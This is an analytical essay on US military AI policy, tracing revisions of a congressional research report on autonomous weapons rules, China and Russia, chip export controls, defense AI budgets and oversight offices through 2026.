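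Support for a treaty has since grown, and many governments now favor banning certain autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for more talks, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States supported that resolution but opposed a similar one in late 2025.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The Geneva group was supposed to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a CCW review conference that November. It is unclear what the conference decided. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a binding rule.

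### Revisions to the directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the 2012 text. It was the first major revision of the directive and came more than two years after the last known version of R45178. The core of the policy "remains unchanged", according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), an article from DOD's news service.

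Some details did change. The new text also exempts supervised defensive weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, as long as they fire at equipment. The ship's gun from the earlier example would now be exempt even on a ship with no crew. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaced the chairman as an approving official. The under secretary for research now helps approve weapons before development, and the under secretary for acquisition helps approve them before fielding. DOD also set up a working group to advise the approving officials and required AI-enabled weapons to follow its ethical principles for AI.

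DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes DOD as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review process is in practice without knowing how many weapons have been submitted to the senior officials and how many they have rejected.

The March 2026 edition of the primer (Congressional Research Service, 2026) dates the latest update of DOD Directive 3000.09 to January 2023 and reports that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The edition predates NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive had never before had a fixed schedule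 for revision. It is unclear whether DOD met the 3 September deadline, so parts of the 2023 rules may no longer apply.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth to object to the short deadline. He feared that weaker testing would lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries, and that those countries might then restrict US bases or flights. An adversary could also deliberately cause such an attack by manipulating a weapon that DOD had fielded too quickly. Gallego did not show that anyone was planning this, and he asked whether DOD had looked into it. But his concern fits research showing that deceptive inputs can easily mislead image classifiers.

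DOD was meanwhile preparing to use more of these weapons. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set deadlines for the work (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

Analysts disagree about how far the directive's definitions need to change. *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) calls for tighter definitions instead, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

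The broader definition would help with software that recommends targets, which Gallego also asked about. Suppose a program finds a hundred possible targets and an officer approves them all, spending a few seconds on each. The officer has formally selected every target, so a weapon that attacks them can count as semi-autonomous and usually avoid senior review, even though the software did most of the selecting. Tighter wording could solve this too, but only if it specified how much an officer must know and check before approving a target.

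## China, Russia and the questions put to Congress

The military argument against limits on autonomous weapons depends on how strong America's rivals are, and CRS treats China as the main rival. Hoadley and Lucas called it the "most ambitious competitor" to the United States in AI in 2018, and by November 2020 Sayler called it the "closest competitor".

### China's plan and its price

The report's case begins with China's 2017 plan to lead in AI by 2030. Hoadley and Lucas wrote that China would do this "with over $150 billion in government funding". In January 2019 Sayler replaced this with a goal of building a core AI industry worth over 150 billion RMB, or about $21.7 billion, by 2020. A footnote in the November 2020 version explains that the figure was the hoped-for value of the whole industry and that there are no credible public figures for Chinese spending on military AI.

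The difference matters because an industry's value, unlike a government budget, includes private sales, such as face recognition cameras sold to shopping centers.

The mistake looks like a confusion of yuan with dollars, which would make the 2018 figure about seven times too high. It may instead come from the Chinese plan's 2030 target of 1 trillion RMB for the core industry, worth about $150 billion in 2017. In that case, Hoadley and Lucas had the right amount and year but mistook the size of an industry for public spending, and Sayler's correction makes China's ambitions look smaller than they were by giving only the 2020 target. In November 2020, the report still said, also mistakenly, that China aimed for "world leading levels" of AI investment. The plan uses that phrase for theories, technologies and applications.

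Most of CRS's evidence of Chinese progress in AI is civilian. Baidu's speech software passed human performance in 2015, almost a year before Microsoft's, and Chinese teams won the leading image recognition contest in 2016 and 2017. The main military example is weaker, a flight of 1,000 drones at an airshow by a university with military ties. A later media report showed a similar swarm destroying a missile launcher, but only in a computer simulation.

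Civilian progress may matter more in China, however, because, according to CRS, few boundaries separate Chinese companies, universities, the military and the central government. In 2017 the government created a commission for "military-civil fusion" to move AI from companies and laboratories to the armed forces faster. Google declined to renew its Maven contract, which a Chinese company would probably find much harder to do. CRS also cites an estimate that China would hold 30% of the world's data by 2030. This is a crude measure of military potential because some data, such as footage of shoppers, does not help a program with military tasks such as recognizing submarines.

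Chinese investors put an estimated $1.3 billion into US AI companies between 2010 and 2017. That averages about $160 million a year, far less than the $8 billion that US venture capitalists invested in AI in 2018, according to an estimate Sayler cites. The concern was access to technology. Hoadley and Lucas gave the example of Neurala, a Boston startup whose software interested the US Air Force in March 2017. Haiyin Capital, a Chinese state-run investment firm, invested in Neurala before the Air Force could make an offer. Sayler later dropped this example, although it explains the concern better than the investment total does.

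CRS also lists several Chinese weaknesses. Favored research institutions got a disproportionate share of public money, and the state risked investing beyond market demand. Over half of American data scientists had more than ten years' experience, while about half of China's had less than five. This gap was likely to shrink, since someone with four years' experience in 2017 would have thirteen now. China published more AI papers than the United States from 2011 to 2015 but ranked 34th in the world for their quality, as measured by citations. The ranking appears to be an average per paper, so a country with many excellent papers and even more weak ones could rank low.

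Analysts disagreed about the Chinese military. It had not fought a war in decades, which could be a weakness but might also leave it freer to develop new ideas. Its commanders were used to central control and distrusted their subordinates, so they might distrust machines as well. Some experts expected China to take more risks and field less safe systems. Jason Matheny, then director of the intelligence community's research agency, told CRS that a centralized push could bring a big win or a big failure.

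Sayler also raises concerns about spying, citing testimony that China was involved in more than 90% of the economic espionage cases the Justice Department brought from 2011 to 2018 that alleged a benefit to a foreign state. The figure partly reflects where investigators looked. Andrew Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that China had limited reasons to steal AI in particular until recently. He argues this is changing because the leading models are starting to give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. He adds that many American AI developers have little experience of sophisticated espionage, and that their business often relies on giving enormous numbers of people access to their technology.

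### The missing passage on chips

In January 2019 Sayler cut a passage that now looks like one of the most farsighted in the 2018 text. Hoadley and Lucas had written that analysts were "particularly concerned" about Chinese investment in graphics processing units, the specialized chips that run AI software. American companies made better ones, and China might have been trying to catch up. The revised report still mentioned that in September 2017 President Trump had blocked a Chinese firm from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an American chipmaker.

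CRS did not explain the cut. The passage was somewhat muddled because it did not separate investing in chipmakers from buying chips. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, can stop a Chinese company from taking over an American chipmaker, but only export controls can stop the same company from buying chips.

Export controls became central to US policy in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It tightened the rules a year later. The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In December 2025, the president said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a share of the revenue.

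Chips are an attractive target for export controls because training a leading model takes huge numbers of them and, unlike ideas, inspectors can count them. But the controls also reduce American companies' sales and give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, argues that promoting American AI abroad can also protect the United States.

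### Russia

CRS's assessment of Russia changed more than its assessment of China. In April 2018 Hoadley and Lucas thought Russia might be "another potentially serious rival". Nine months later Sayler wrote that its AI development "lags significantly behind" that of the United States and China. She cited Russia's AI market, worth about $12 million in 2017, and its rank of 20th in the world by number of AI startups. By November 2020 she had replaced these figures with the fact that no Russian company appeared on a list of the top 100 AI startups.

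The two versions differ on Russia because they emphasize different evidence, not because Russia had suddenly become weaker. Hoadley and Lucas had already noted that it invested less than its rivals, but they gave more weight to its military plans, while Sayler's new evidence was commercial. Startup rankings are a poor guide to a country that gets most of its weapons from state-controlled companies. Both versions include the counterargument that Russia became a disruptive force in cyberspace without ever leading in internet technology.

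CRS also doubted that Russia could pay for its plans. Sayler reported in the November 2020 version that Russian military spending had fallen by 20% in 2017 and would probably fall again from 2020 through 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and its military spending has since risen steeply.

Russia's clearest target was to make 30% of its military equipment robotic by 2025. There seems to be no public count showing whether it succeeded. Russia now builds so many small drones that they may far outnumber its tanks, guns and aircraft, so it could have passed 30% by number of items, though probably not by cost. The target is also a weak measure of AI, because CRS's definition of a robot includes machines under direct human control, and people fly most of Russia's small drones by remote control.

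Claims about individual machines need similar caution. CRS repeats a report that Nerehta, an uncrewed ground vehicle, "outperformed" crewed combat vehicles in a test, but the claim came from Russia. Russian military researchers reported in 2018 that Uran-9, another uncrewed vehicle, had repeatedly lost contact with its operators in Syria.

### Five questions, then six

The report's summary lists questions for Congress. Hoadley and Lucas wrote five, about the balance of commercial and government funding, acquisition reform, oversight, regulation and foreign competitors. In January 2019 Sayler added a sixth, on how to balance research on AI and autonomous systems with "ethical considerations". Earlier protests at Google over Maven may explain the addition. The wording presents ethics mainly as a constraint on research, although a weapon is also less useful to commanders if they cannot trust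 it to operate within the law.

The question about competitors changed the most. In 2018 the report asked how to protect AI from exploitation by competitors and "preserve a U.S. advantage in the field". From 2019 it asked what Congress could do to "help manage the AI competition globally". The newer wording seems broader, since managing a competition could include talks with China or shared safety rules as well as trying to win. But the discussion later in the report hardly changed. It still warned of foreign exploitation of American technology and still described the review of Chinese investments as the remedy.

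Official language has since become more competitive. In November 2024 the commission that heard Lohn's testimony recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence before China.

### Funding and the missing budget line

In CRS's figures, Department of Defense (DOD) spending on AI appears to have quadrupled between fiscal years 2016 and 2021, to $2.5 billion, mainly because the later figure includes autonomy. DOD's *Defense Budget Overview* (2020) splits the $2.5 billion into $1.7 billion for autonomy and $0.8 billion for AI.

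| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Just over $600 million | AI contracts |
| 2017 | Over $800 million | AI contracts |
| 2020 | $927 million | AI in the budget request |
| 2021 | $0.8 billion | AI in the budget request |
| 2021 | $2.5 billion | AI and autonomy in the budget request |

Without autonomy, the increase since 2016 is about a third, and the 2021 request for AI was lower than the one for 2020. Even these figures are not fully comparable, because contracts leave out the salaries of DOD's own researchers and Congress can approve more or less than DOD requests. There is a reasonable case for counting autonomy, since much of it uses AI. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) assessed the two together.

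A better total is hard to produce because AI has no program element, the budget line under which DOD lists money for a given activity. If the Army buys a radar with software that identifies aircraft, the software's cost is included in the radar's line. Research money is spread over lines such as "Dominant Information Sciences and Methods". Hoadley and Lucas suggested that Congress might create a separate line for AI. Sayler added that such a line could give "false precision", because someone would still have to decide how much of the radar's cost to count as AI.

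DOD's inspector general found in June 2020 that each military service defined AI differently, and that people within one service sometimes disagreed on the definition. The Army could therefore report a project as AI that the Navy would leave out. The inspector general recommended a process to account for AI projects accurately, which would be more useful than a new budget line without an agreed definition.

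### New offices and a commission

When the first version of R45178 appeared, DOD's research and engineering office supervised AI loosely and the services largely pursued it independently. An advisory board had recommended a central AI organization in 2016, but DOD did not create one until June 2018, two months after the report. It was called the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC).

JAIC had a six-year budget of $1.75 billion, and other parts of DOD had to coordinate with it on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year. A service could run many smaller projects without coordinating. JAIC first focused on maintenance and disaster relief, then moved to combat, and in May 2020 it awarded the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton an $800 million contract to "bring AI to the battlefield". By that November, a new director had shifted its focus to databases and software tools for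 the rest of DOD. These three priorities in about two years suggest that DOD had not decided what a central AI office should do.

DOD closed JAIC in 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office. The office of the Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO) replaced it. The CDAO at first reported to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025 DOD made the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead, so the department's research side is again responsible for AI, as it was in April 2018.

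Congress also used the NDAA for fiscal year 2019 to create the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which studied American competitiveness and issued its final report in 2021. The commission could recommend laws but not enforce anything, and JAIC's main job was to spread the use of AI. CRS had called the lack of an independent body for safety standards perhaps the most immediate concern, and neither organization filled that role.

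### Reviewing foreign investments

The same NDAA included the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). Before 2018, CFIUS could generally review an investment only if it gave a foreigner control of an American business. FIRRMA let CFIUS also review some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, such as those that give the investor a board seat or access to technical secrets. An investment like Haiyin's in Neurala could now face review even if it gave Haiyin no control. CFIUS may also consider whether the investor's country has a declared goal of acquiring a critical technology, which fits China's 2017 plan well.

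In November 2020 Sayler cited early research that found a correlation between the reform and a drop in Chinese investment in US AI companies. The reform probably contributed, but China had also begun restricting its companies' foreign investments in late 2016.

CRS suggested that Congress monitor how agencies carried out FIRRMA. More than two years after Congress passed FIRRMA and a companion law on export controls, NSCAI found key parts of both still unfinished. The departments of Commerce, Treasury and State did not have enough technical expertise to design and enforce the rules.

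### Oversight in 2026

In January 2026 DOD issued an AI strategy that prioritizes speed. According to GAO, it calls for a wartime footing and an "AI first" force, and sets new development timelines. It also changes what DOD means by "Responsible AI". Earlier guidance used the term to mean applying DOD's ethical principles, partly on the theory that troops adopt a system faster if they trust it. The new strategy adds that DOD should use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, which is essentially the position DOD took in its dispute with Anthropic.

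In R45178, CRS reported that DOD had more than 600 active AI projects, based on an interview from August 2019. As of February 2026, DOD reported 378 AI use cases. DOD is very unlikely to be using less AI now. The two counts probably measure different things, since one use case, such as recognizing targets, may involve several projects. Congress still cannot tell from such counts how quickly military AI is growing.

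GAO found that the CDAO's office had supported responsible use of AI since 2022 but had trouble with staffing and collaboration across DOD. It recommended that the office define roles in its responsible AI forum and how often it meets. These are basic steps for a department that adopted its ethical principles in February 2020. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering DOD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

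The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) of its fiscal year 2027 budget lists requests for $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. The total is 45 times the 2021 figure of $2.5 billion, but this comparison is even less reliable than CRS's because the new categories also include communications networks and remotely piloted drones.

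Most of the money is also uncertain. The AI figure includes $46 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal", mainly computing infrastructure, and the figure for autonomous systems includes $39.2 billion for a drone program. Both are mandatory funds, which would come from a separate budget bill rather than the yearly spending laws. Without them, the two requests total $27.3 billion.

In September the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported disagreements over weapons funding for 2027 within and between the administration and Congress. Lawmakers can use the NDAA for that year to make GAO's recommendations binding or to demand clearer figures on AI. They have less control over the mandatory funds, since the NDAA authorizes yearly spending. DOD's request assumes that Congress will provide those funds through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority.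 Senate rules largely limit such bills to provisions that directly affect the budget, so lawmakers would struggle to attach conditions on how DOD may use the AI it buys.
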